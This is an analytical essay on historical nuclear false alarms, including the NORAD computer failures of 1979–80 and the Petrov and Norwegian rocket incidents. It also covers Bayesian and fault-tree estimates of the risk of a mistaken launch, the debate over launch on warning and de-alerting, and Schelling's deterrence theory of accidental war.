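On 5 October 1960 the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, signalled a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, as Wright recounts in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar was picking up echoes from the rising moon. Its designers had not considered the moon as a possible source, so the 99.9% figure was worthless. According to Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*, NORAD followed its procedure and called Greenland to have someone check the radar. It is unclear how long the alarm lasted.

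On 9 November 1979, displays at all four command posts showed an all-out Soviet attack because simulated data had entered NORAD's live computer system. The cause is not entirely clear, and investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to routine testing on an overworked computer system, while people often attribute it to a training tape loaded by mistake.

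The simulated attack looked realistic, with missiles aimed at command centres, bombers and silos. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their planes and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that NORAD took only three minutes to recognise and correct the error. It is also uncertain how seriously people took the alarm. Defense Department officials soon told reporters that staff had been sceptical and had not thought the alert urgent enough to notify top officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts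 U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979).

The satellites and radars were working normally that morning. The false data entered through the computers that combined their reports, so all four command posts received the same error, and the agreement between their displays was not evidence of an attack. The satellite data helped because the fault had not affected them. NORAD later set up a separate facility so that its staff could develop and test changes without using the live system.

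In June 1980, a 46-cent computer chip failed in NORAD's communications equipment and caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into 2s at random. NORAD could not see the error because it had no display of what it was sending.

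Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events from declassified documents, which differ on some details. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft, and they started the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then the display showed 2,020 long-range missiles. A few minutes later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed.

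Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts had different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a Missile Display Conference at 2:39 and raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference ten minutes later. The airborne command post of the Pacific Command took off. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false reading. That night Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to ring the president when he learned that the warning was false, an incident known as the "3 a.m. phone call".

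Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings reappeared, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft. The command posts' conference ended four minutes after the first false reading, but Strategic Air Command waited another 13 minutes to cancel its alert.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near war, because people had correctly judged the data and every further step required the involvement of senior leaders. They also called the order to the bomber crews prudent. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project instead stresses that operators could see from their direct sensor data that nothing was coming, yet still gave weight to a display of random numbers. It finds no good reason for either conference on 3 June, and argues that having a person in the loop guarantees little if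 that person follows a checklist that assumes an attack could come at any minute.

Both are right about part of the incident. It ended well short of a launch, and nobody involved appears to have wanted to go further. But the people who knew the data were false took half an hour to act fully on that knowledge, about the flight time of a missile from Russia. A fault that produced a consistent picture, as one did in November 1979, would have removed two of their three reasons for doubt.

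NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should check NORAD's reports against the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, later put the cost of fixing the chip and the test procedures at over $16 million.

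### Soviet and Russian false alarms

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at its command centre, reported the warning as a false alarm. In the popular account, he alone prevented a nuclear war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, claims that only his doubts stopped a retaliatory launch.

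Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He did not expect the United States to attack without warning, or to begin a war with so few missiles. The system had entered service only the year before and had a record of faults. The satellite's visual images showed no launch, and no radar had confirmed one. According to a study by Chatham House, the London policy institute, the computer also rated its report at the highest level of reliability, which made him more suspicious because the system should not have been able to reach that level under the conditions. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were 50/50.

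A commission found that the software had processed the satellite signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. According to Chatham House, other satellites in the system had given readings that matched the first satellite's. These readings were much weaker evidence than independent confirmation would have been, because satellites with the same kind of sensor and the same software can make the same mistake.

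Podvig argues in his 2025 paper that people have exaggerated the danger. The alarm appears to have gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. There is no evidence that officers there were ready to treat it as a real attack or considered acting on it. Petrov's report helped, but they would probably have recognised the alarm as false without it. At most, they could have obtained the preliminary command from the leadership, and the procedure would then have required them to wait for explosions, which would never have come.

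Chatham House takes a more alarming view and writes that the incident could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. It stresses that US-Soviet relations were very bad. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner they took for an American spy plane. But its account of the procedure is close to Podvig's. It accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on warning, and describes the step Petrov helped to avert as a preliminary command. It estimates that officials had 8 to 15 minutes to check the alarm.

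Podvig's reading is the better supported of the two because it explains what would have had to happen after a wrong report from Petrov. However, it depends on officials following the procedure, and the evidence for that procedure comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. A preliminary command would also have removed a physical barrier to launching at a tense time, leaving the forces more exposed to any further error. Petrov probably prevented a dangerous alert, but he prevented a war only if frightened leaders would have abandoned a plan designed to let them wait.

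On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the message apparently did not reach the radar operators. The rocket was much larger than those Norway had previously launched from the site, and on radar it resembled an American submarine-launched missile.

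According to the popular version, which Phillips quotes from a Canadian parliamentary report, President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase" went into alert mode for the first time. The crisis ended after about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for a response, when it became clear that the rocket was heading out to sea. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase.

Podvig thinks Yeltsin probably did not activate his terminal on 25 January. No disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. A Russian news agency also reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story. Russia had no such defences in the region. Even if the terminals had been active, the leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command,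 and no account claims that they did. If Podvig is right, nobody was close to making a launch decision during the supposed eight-minute countdown.

Less famous Soviet false alarms resembled the American one of November 1979. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how it worked, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. Another command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody started the procedure for retaliation.

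### How likely an alarm is to be real

Petrov's odds of 50/50 show how hard it is to judge an alarm from the signal alone. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how often real attacks happen compared with false alarms. If *a* is the expected number of real attacks a year, *f* is the number of false alarms a year, and every real attack sets off an alarm, then Bayes' rule gives:

probability that an alarm is real = *a* / (*a* + *f*)

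Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is one serious false alarm a year and a 0.1% yearly chance of a real attack. The probability that an alarm is real is then 0.001 / 1.001, or about 0.1%. If a crisis raises the chance of attack a hundredfold, to 10%, that probability becomes 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. Even then, a president who launched in response to an alarm would have a ten in eleven chance of responding to a false one.

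A second sensor can change these figures a great deal. Suppose it detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms one in a thousand of the first sensor's false alarms. If the two sensors fail independently, they will produce a joint false alarm only once in a thousand years. But they may share a fault, so the last row of the table assumes that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that always affects both.

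| What the sensors report | Chance that the attack is real, normal times | Chance that the attack is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack, and there is no second sensor | 0.1% | 9% |
| One reports an attack, an independent second sensor does not | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors both report an attack | 50% | 99% |
| Both report an attack, but they can share a fault | 1% | 50% |

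The second sensor is most useful when it detects nothing. Even in a crisis, the probability that the attack is real then falls from 9% to 0.1%. American command posts faced this situation in June 1980.

Attack reports from two independent sensors are strong evidence in a crisis. In normal times they leave only even odds that the attack is real, because real attacks are then as rare as joint false alarms. A fault shared by both sensors removes most of the evidence the second one adds. In the example, it raises the rate of joint false alarms from one every thousand years to about one every ten. If every false alarm came from a shared fault, the second report would give the president no further evidence of an attack.

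Planners have been too confident that two warning systems that measure different things will not give false alarms at the same time. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, once judged the chance of this to be "infinitesimal". That is reasonable for the physics of the sensors, but their data passed through shared computers and communications, where the failures of 1979 and 1980 happened.

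The assumption of one serious false alarm a year is plausible. In 1969 a White House analyst expected about one a year from the new warning satellite, and the three mistaken Threat Assessment Conferences of 1979 and 1980 suggest a similar rate. The assumed chance of a real attack is much less certain, since nobody has observed one. A crisis may also increase the number of false alarms, as forces move and nervous operators report more. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, a single alarm during the crisis would be real only about 1% of the time.

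The content of the alarm also matters. A report of five missiles is weaker evidence of an attack than a report of a thousand, because a real first strike would hardly ever consist of five. Petrov's reasoning was sound in this respect, but it would not have helped the officers who saw the November 1979 display, which looked just as they would have expected an attack to look.

### States with a launch-on-warning option

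The United States has had a launch-on-warning option since the late 1970s. According to the National Security Archive, George W. Bush warned as a candidate that high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch", and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither changed the posture as president, and no later administration is known to have dropped the option.

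Russia can also launch on warning. Its 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies. A November 2024 revision added reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons, and does not require the attack to be nuclear. Blair argued that launch on warning had become central to Soviet strategy as sensors improved. Podvig disagrees, and thinks the doctrine may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain and that the older practice of waiting for explosions may well continue. If Russia did change its practice, he expects false alarms to become more dangerous.

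China appears to be developing the ability to launch on warning. For several years, the US Department of Defense's annual reports on Chinese forces have described work towards an "early warning counterstrike", which combines warning satellites and radars with missiles that can launch quickly from silos. Outsiders cannot say with confidence how far this had become routine practice by 2026. Phillips, writing before China's build-up, did not believe that any state apart from the United States and Russia had a launch-on-warning policy.

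### Giving up launch on warning

American officials disagreed about launch on warning from the start. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reportedly told a general that the United States would never do it, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive an attack. Paul Nitze, a veteran hawk, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Odom argued in 1979 that the sensors were not good enough, and that American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

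Supporters of launch on warning argued that it strengthened deterrence. Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, wrote in 1970 that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet attack on American silos "relatively risky and unattractive". An attacker gains nothing by destroying an empty silo. On this view, a state that gives up the option invites a first strike, because its enemy can then expect to find the missiles still in their silos.

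This argument supports having the ability to launch on warning more than it supports using it. An attacker has to worry about a prompt launch as long as one is technically possible, whatever the president privately intends. RAND analysts took a similar position in 1975. They favoured the capability but opposed openly declaring the policy. A directive signed by President Reagan stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner" but would leave Soviet planners uncertain. The drawback is that keeping the option requires forces to train for it. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. A president who privately meant to wait would have only a few minutes to hear his options, and he would hear them from people who had practised launching on warning.

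Phillips proposes a firm rule that no missile may be launched until a nuclear explosion has confirmed the attack. The rule would delay a launch by a few minutes and require almost no new equipment, but if the attack were real, the state would lose many of its missiles in silos. Whether a state can accept that loss depends mainly on which other weapons would survive, such as those on submarines. Soviet planners accepted heavy losses. In one document they assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

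De-alerting goes further by physically changing weapons so that nobody can launch them quickly, even if ordered to. Crews could pile earth on the silo lids, remove batteries or guidance parts, pin open a switch in a place that takes time to reach, or store the warheads away from the missiles. These changes would rule out launch on warning and slow down an unauthorised launch.

Opponents of de-alerting reply that in a crisis governments could race to make their missiles ready again, each fearing that the other was ahead. The side that finished first could attack while the other's crews were still clearing earth from their silos, and even defensive preparations could look like the start of an attack. The danger would be smaller if both sides took equally long to restore their weapons and kept some forces that the other could not destroy.

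Phillips's rule avoids this race because the missiles stay ready throughout. But a rival cannot check whether a government will follow the rule, while it may be able to see by satellite whether a silo lid is covered with earth.

Some defenders of land-based missiles deny that there is a problem. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings Nearly Led to War*, Huessy disputes the charge that the missiles are on a "hair trigger", and the Hart and Goldwater report supports his view that the 1980 alarms were far from causing a launch. But operators stopped those alarms before they reached the president. The alarms show how duty officers handle a doubtful signal, but they provide little evidence of what a president would do with ten minutes left and two sensor systems in agreement.

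## How likely an unintended nuclear war is

No leader has ever launched nuclear weapons on a false alarm, so nobody can estimate the chance of it by counting past cases. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the absence of a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia from 1975 to 2012 rules out, with 95% confidence, a yearly probability above about 8%. But those 37 years barely help distinguish a yearly probability of 1% from one in a million.

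Analysts estimate the chance of an unintended nuclear war by dividing the path to it into steps, because some of the early steps have happened many times. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains the method with the example of Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. That month, a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde tyres had already failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the chance of a fire and a crash, multiplied the probabilities of the steps, and perhaps grounded the fleet in time.

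For nuclear war, the multiplication looks like this:

yearly rate of war = yearly rate of triggering events × chance that the first barrier fails × chance that the next barrier then fails × …

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes an example that Hellman published in 2008. He estimated that 0.06 triggering events occur a year and that each has a one-in-three chance of becoming a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives an annual probability of full-scale war between 0.02% (0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.5% (0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5). The rate of triggering events is based on only three incidents, and Baum and colleagues point out that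 with slightly different luck there could have been one or five. No record exists for the last two steps.

### The fault tree for a mistaken launch

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a failure can happen. The analyst starts with the failure and works backwards to its causes. An OR gate joins alternative causes, so the analyst adds their rates. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, so the analyst multiplies by the probability of each.

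Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm. It follows the American series of conferences and treats the Russian procedure as roughly equivalent. In calm times, a false alarm leads to a launch if it reaches a Threat Assessment Conference, officers raise it to a Missile Attack Conference, and the leaders order the launch. In a crisis, a launch can also begin with a low-level alarm that operators fail to explain in time. The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

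A crisis adds another route to unintended nuclear war because of how NORAD weighed evidence. *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of these justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis the intelligence would already point towards an attack, so a false signal from a single sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD might also count a failed sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs could have disabled it.

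The chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where *w* is the decision time and *y* is the average time operators need to explain an alarm. If *y* is 3.5 minutes, the chance is 0.3% when the decision time is 20 minutes and 42% when it is three minutes.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms (Missile Display Conferences) | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
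| Threat Assessment Conferences | None in four years out of seven, two in each of the others | American records, 1977–83 |
| Chance that a crisis begins | Most likely 2% a year, at most 6% | The Cuban crisis, with or without lesser ones |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban crisis |
| Average time to explain a low-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
| Chance that leaders launch, in calm times | One third on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
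| Chance that leaders launch, in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No cases |

Barrett and colleagues drew values for the inputs at random from these ranges 10,000 times. Analysts disagree about whether leaders would ever believe an alarm in calm times, so the team also ran a version in which launches happen only in a crisis.

| Yearly probability of a mistaken launch | Launches possible at any time | Launches only in a crisis |
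|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The upper end of the main range is 350 times the lower end. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

Crises account for about half the risk in the main version, although with average inputs the two countries spend only about 14 hours a year in crisis. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as a calm day. Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from four inputs: the decision time, the number of Threat Assessment Conferences, whether an alarm shows land-based or submarine-launched missiles, and the chance that leaders launch. Terrorism matters much less than ordinary false alarms, which lead to a mistaken Missile Attack Conference about once a century at the median. Terrorist explosions do so less than once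 in a thousand years.

The chance that leaders launch is the weakest of these inputs. For a crisis, its average is set at one half because the true value is unknown. Its effect is large, because dividing the 1% mean risk from crises by their average rate of 2.7% a year gives about 0.4 mistaken launches per crisis. Because the published figures are rounded, the result could be anywhere from 0.2 to nearly 0.6. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even, but he meant war by any route, not just a mistaken launch.

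Barrett and colleagues estimate how likely leaders are to launch if they consider doing so in calm times. They start by treating every probability as equally likely, then adjust for experience. If leaders have considered a launch *n* times and decided against it each time, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). They count the 1995 rocket as one such occasion, which gives one third. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin faced any such decision. If he is right, *n* is zero and the estimate rises to one half, even though the near miss was less serious than they assumed.

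The same rule applies to the step from a Threat Assessment Conference to a Missile Attack Conference. Suppose there are *r* such alarms a year for 37 years and officers raise none of them to the higher level. The average chance that they raise the next one is 1/(37*r* + 2), and multiplying by *r* gives about 2.6% a year if *r* is 2 and 2.7% if *r* is 20. In this simplified version, the number of alarms hardly matters. Barrett and colleagues noticed a weaker form of this effect in their own results, where halving the number of alarms does not halve the risk. The part of their estimate that covers calm periods therefore depends less on the alarm records than on how long the United States has gone without a Missile Attack Conference.

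### Routes outside the 2013 model

Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers* (2016) added fault trees for a conventional war that turns nuclear and for the Soviet automatic launch system, but did not assign probabilities to them. In the tree for conventional war, fighting breaks out near Russia and draws in American forces, an American action crosses a Russian nuclear threshold, Russia uses a short-range nuclear weapon, and the nuclear exchange grows. The American action might be intentional, such as bombing a command post without realising what it meant to Moscow, or a mistake, such as hitting the wrong target.

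Barrett also pointed out that one side may see a crisis when the other does not. In November 1983 Soviet leaders reportedly suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a nuclear strike, while NATO saw no crisis. A model that counts only the crises both sides recognise will miss such periods.

Baum and colleagues tried to model every route to nuclear war. Their 14 scenarios fall into two groups. In six, a state that knows it is not under nuclear attack strikes first, after a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis that escalates either on purpose or inadvertently. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of these begin with a real explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm.

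Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the war of 1945, in what they believed was the largest dataset of its kind. They did not calculate a probability from it because they would have needed to know how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. The number of incidents in each scenario is also a poor guide to how often that scenario occurs. They expect that they found a large share of the conventional wars and of the incidents involving the United States, but few of those involving nuclear terrorism.

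### From a yearly chance to a lifetime

Even if the chance of an unintended nuclear war is small in any one year, it is larger over several decades. If such wars occur at a constant average rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt).

| Yearly rate | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (bottom of Barrett and colleagues' range) | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
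| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9% (their median) | 9% | 36% | 59% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 7% (top of their range) | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war from all causes at roughly 1% a year, which makes a war more likely than not over an 85-year life. Barrett and colleagues estimate the risk from mistaken launches alone at anywhere from 1% to near certainty over 50 years.

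When the annual rate of war is uncertain, the chance of war over 50 years has to be calculated for each possible rate and then averaged. Putting the 2% mean into the formula instead would wrongly give 63%. For example, if the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 4%, the mean is 2%, but the chance of war over 50 years is half of 86%, or 43%.

The rate can also change over time. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, and he uses a constant rate only because nobody can predict when the next such month will come. War becomes almost certain in the long run if the rate stays above some fixed level greater than zero. But if the rate starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of war over all future time is only about 13%.

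### What a near miss shows

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which tails means no war. The coin has landed on tails every time so far, and if it had always fallen flat, one might conclude that it was heavily weighted towards tails. But in 1962 it teetered on its edge, which he takes as evidence of danger. Others take the same history as evidence that the safeguards work. Baum and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lewis and co-authors, which argues that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had.

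The disagreement arises partly because a single incident is evidence about several of the steps that could lead to a launch. The chip failure of June 1980 was a reason to expect more false alarms from NORAD's equipment. But duty officers rejected the false data, which was a reason to think that such alarms were less likely to lead to a launch. The incident could therefore raise or lower the overall estimate.

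How strongly an incident indicates danger depends on how many barriers remained and how reliable they were. At Goldsboro the last barrier was a switch of an unreliable type, so the accident is strong evidence of danger. In June 1980 several barriers to a launch remained, which makes the alarm much weaker evidence about the chance of war.

The facts of an incident may also be in dispute. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25% that a Soviet submarine off Cuba would have fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962, because one of two officers reportedly wanted to use it. Baum and colleagues note that in other accounts the crew never came close to firing it. Even if the officers did disagree, a single argument is a poor basis for a percentage, and Hellman concedes that no precise figure is possible.

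Secrecy has the opposite effect, making the record understate the danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials who favoured invading Cuba did not know that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons, and this did not become public until 1992. Any list of near misses compiled before then would have omitted one of the greatest dangers of the crisis. Survivorship bias also makes the absence of a large nuclear war look more reassuring than it is, because if one of these incidents had led to such a war, few people would be left to count it.

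Hellman is right that near misses contain information, but the risk of nuclear war is harder to estimate than the risk of a Concorde crash. Engineers could compare the Concorde's tyres with those of other airliners and look up how often fuel leaks had caused fires elsewhere. Nuclear analysts have no other set of superpowers to compare. Hellman proposes using war games and past failures of conventional deterrence, such as the outbreak of the First World War. But players in a war game know that nobody will die, and the leaders of 1914 did not face nuclear retaliation.

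### Whether barriers fail together

Multiplying average failure rates understates the risk if the barriers can fail together, as with the safety systems in a warhead. Suppose a false alarm must pass three barriers, each of which fails 5% of the time in calm periods and 50% in a crisis, and one alarm in ten comes during a crisis. Each barrier then fails 9.5% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.09% chance that all three fail. The correct figure is 1.3%, about 15 times as high, because a crisis weakens all three at once.

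Barrett and colleagues avoid the worst of this error by calculating the risk separately for calm periods and crises, but within each they mostly treat the inputs as unrelated. In a real crisis, though, the officers who assess an alarm and the president who hears their assessment share the same fears and rely on the same intelligence. The National Academies therefore ask analysts to include events and human errors that affect several parts of a system at once.

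Barrett's RAND paper adds that two sensor systems can agree because both have correctly detected a missile that is not part of a nuclear attack. A long-range missile with a conventional warhead would look like a nuclear attack to both satellites and radars.

Dependence between events can also lower the risk. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes on Cuba followed by an invasion. He kept the crisis secret for a week, during which he and some of the others came to see the danger and turned to a naval blockade. Multiplying probabilities as if the events were independent leaves out this kind of caution as well.

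### Cold War figures and present conditions

The false-alarm records in the 2013 model end in 1983, and NORAD has chosen not to publish the rates since the mid-1980s. Equipment has improved in some respects, but not everywhere or at all times. Barrett reported that Russia had only one working early-warning satellite in November 2015, and he called its coverage a historical low.

Political conditions have changed too. In 2013 Barrett and colleagues thought their crisis rate was probably too high, because it was based mostly on the Cold War. Russia annexed Crimea the next year and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The National Academies reported in 2023 that nearly all contact had ended between American and Russian nuclear scientists, and between the two militaries below the highest levels. They also described possible routes to nuclear war between the United States and China, the United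 States and North Korea, and India and Pakistan. The 2013 model covers none of these conflicts, and each would add to the total rate.

The war in Ukraine also tests the model's crisis inputs. They imply about 0.4 mistaken launches in a three-week crisis, or several in a year of continuous crisis, but none has occurred since 2022. Either the inputs are too pessimistic or the war does not count as a crisis in the model's sense, which is reasonable because the definition rests largely on raised nuclear alert levels. A slight change to the definition would change the answer a great deal.

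Nobody has shown that the old rates are now too high or too low. The National Academies concluded that it was unclear whether the overall risk was rising or falling, but that the uncertainty had grown over recent decades.

### The National Academies' judgement

Congress ordered the National Academies' study in a defence law for 2020, asking which methods could assess such risks. The committee did not produce its own estimate. It found little direct evidence for the probability of nuclear war and noted that analysts often have only expert opinion for some parts of the problem. It called the policy relevance of an overall risk figure "unclear". It saw more promise in comparing policies and in narrower questions, such as how reliably a communications system works.

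The 2013 model is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the overall risk. Its median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, or to 0.5% if only one did. The risk falls because decision times would be longer, so a reduction is believable even if the percentages are not. The model also shows the risk falling by about half if both countries take their forces off alert half the time, but this result is less informative because it follows almost directly from the assumption that no false alarm leads to a launch during those periods.

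### Whether unintended or deliberate war is more likely

To compare the risks of deliberate war and war on a false belief, an analyst using Baum and colleagues' model would need the rate of threats that could provoke a first strike, the chance that such a threat does provoke one, the rate of false beliefs that could lead to war, and the chance that leaders act on them. History offers some evidence about how often wars, crises and false alarms happen, but very little about the chance that leaders then launch. The one nuclear attack by a state, on Japan in 1945, came when no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

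Subtracting one published estimate from another would not give a reliable figure for the risk of deliberate war, because the estimates are too uncertain. Barrett and colleagues' median for mistaken launches is 0.9% a year, with a range of 0.02% to 7%. Hellman's estimate for all causes is about 1% a year, but it is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Their rough agreement is not independent confirmation, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's earlier work.

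The ranking would also depend on how one classifies inadvertent escalation. Baum and colleagues group it with intentional first strikes, but someone concerned with wars that nobody chose at the outset might count it as unintended.

The evidence therefore cannot rank unintended war against deliberate war. It does give good reason to think that a crisis makes both more likely.

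## Whether deterrence can prevent accidental war

The economist Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that deterrence could prevent accidental wars as well as deliberate attacks. Many people at the time trusted it to prevent only deliberate attacks, because a threat of retaliation may restrain a government that is considering an attack but has no effect on a faulty circuit or on seagulls that look like missiles on a radar screen. Schelling defined "accidental war" as a full-scale war that begins with an accident, a false alarm, a misunderstanding or an act of mischief. The term covers both mistaken launches and pre-emptive strikes by governments that an accident has frightened.

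### Schelling's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. An accident, such as a bomb exploding at an airbase, is not yet a war.
2. It leads to war only if somebody decides to fight.
3. A leader makes that decision by comparing what he expects to suffer if he attacks with what he expects to suffer if he waits.
4. The other side can influence both expectations in advance through the forces it builds and the way it operates them, so it can deter the decision.
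5. Accidental war is therefore part of the problem of deterrence, and governments need to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit the claim that accidents alone do not start wars. A faulty chip sent bomber crews to their aircraft, but only a president could have ordered an attack. According to The New York Review of Books, Paul Bracken of Yale later thought it almost inconceivable that a flock of geese misread on a radar screen could still start a war.

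In normal times, a leader deciding whether to attack compares starting a war with having no war at all. After an accident in a crisis, a frightened leader may instead compare it with a worse war that he expects the enemy to start. To deter him then, the enemy has to make attacking first look like a bad choice even as a precaution against being attacked.

The idea of accidental nuclear war rests on what Schelling called a crucial premise, that whoever starts the war gains an enormous advantage. If a leader loses nothing by waiting an hour, he can find out whether war has really begun. He has to hurry only if the enemy could destroy his forces in the meantime.

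### When a frightened leader would strike first

Schelling made his argument in words, but a simple formula captures it. Suppose a leader expects to lose A if he strikes first, B if the enemy strikes first, and nothing if neither side attacks. If the chance of an enemy attack is q, his expected loss from waiting is q × B. A leader who wants to minimise his expected loss will strike when A is smaller than q × B, which is the same as:

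q > A / B

If A is 80 and B is 100, he strikes only if he thinks an enemy attack is more than 80% likely. If A is 30 instead, the threshold drops to 30%. An accident that raised his estimate from 5% to 40% would lead him to strike if A were 30, but not if it were 80.

Survivable forces raise this threshold in two ways. If the enemy's missiles are on submarines he cannot find, his strike will leave the enemy able to retaliate, so A is higher. If his own forces can survive an attack, being struck first does him less harm, so B is lower. With A at 80, reducing B from 100 to 85 raises the threshold from 80% to 94%.

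Threatening a first strike lowers the other side's threshold. Missiles accurate enough to destroy its silos make being struck first worse. If they raise B from 100 to 160 while A stays at 80, the threshold falls to 50%. The threat also raises q, because the other side has more reason to expect an attack. Schelling saw this as a dilemma, because much of what a government does to make attacking look dangerous also makes waiting look dangerous.

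The United States built such missiles anyway, partly because it had promised to defend its allies in Western Europe against larger Soviet conventional forces. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues that this promise would have lost credibility if Washington had fully accepted that each superpower could destroy the other. After the arms control treaties of 1972, the United States spent enormous sums on weapons designed to hit Soviet forces.

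Each leader also knows that the other is making the same calculation. Suppose both would strike first if they thought the chance of being attacked was above 30%, and after an unexplained explosion each sees a 20% chance that the other will mistake it for an attack and hit back. Neither has reason to strike yet. But if each adds 15% for the chance that the other will strike out of fear of being struck, the total is 35%, and both have reason to strike. If each would strike only above 80%, both would wait.

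A leader who hears that enemy missiles are already in the air faces a different choice, because he can no longer strike first. If he launches on a false warning, he starts a war and loses A. If he launches on a true one, he still suffers the attack and loses C, which is probably only a little less than B. He should launch only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds A / (A + B − C). If B is 100 and C is 90, that threshold is 89% when A is 80, and 75% when A is 30. In the false-alarm example above, with two sensors that could share a fault, the chance of a real attack during a crisis was 50%. That is below both thresholds, so on these figures a leader should wait.

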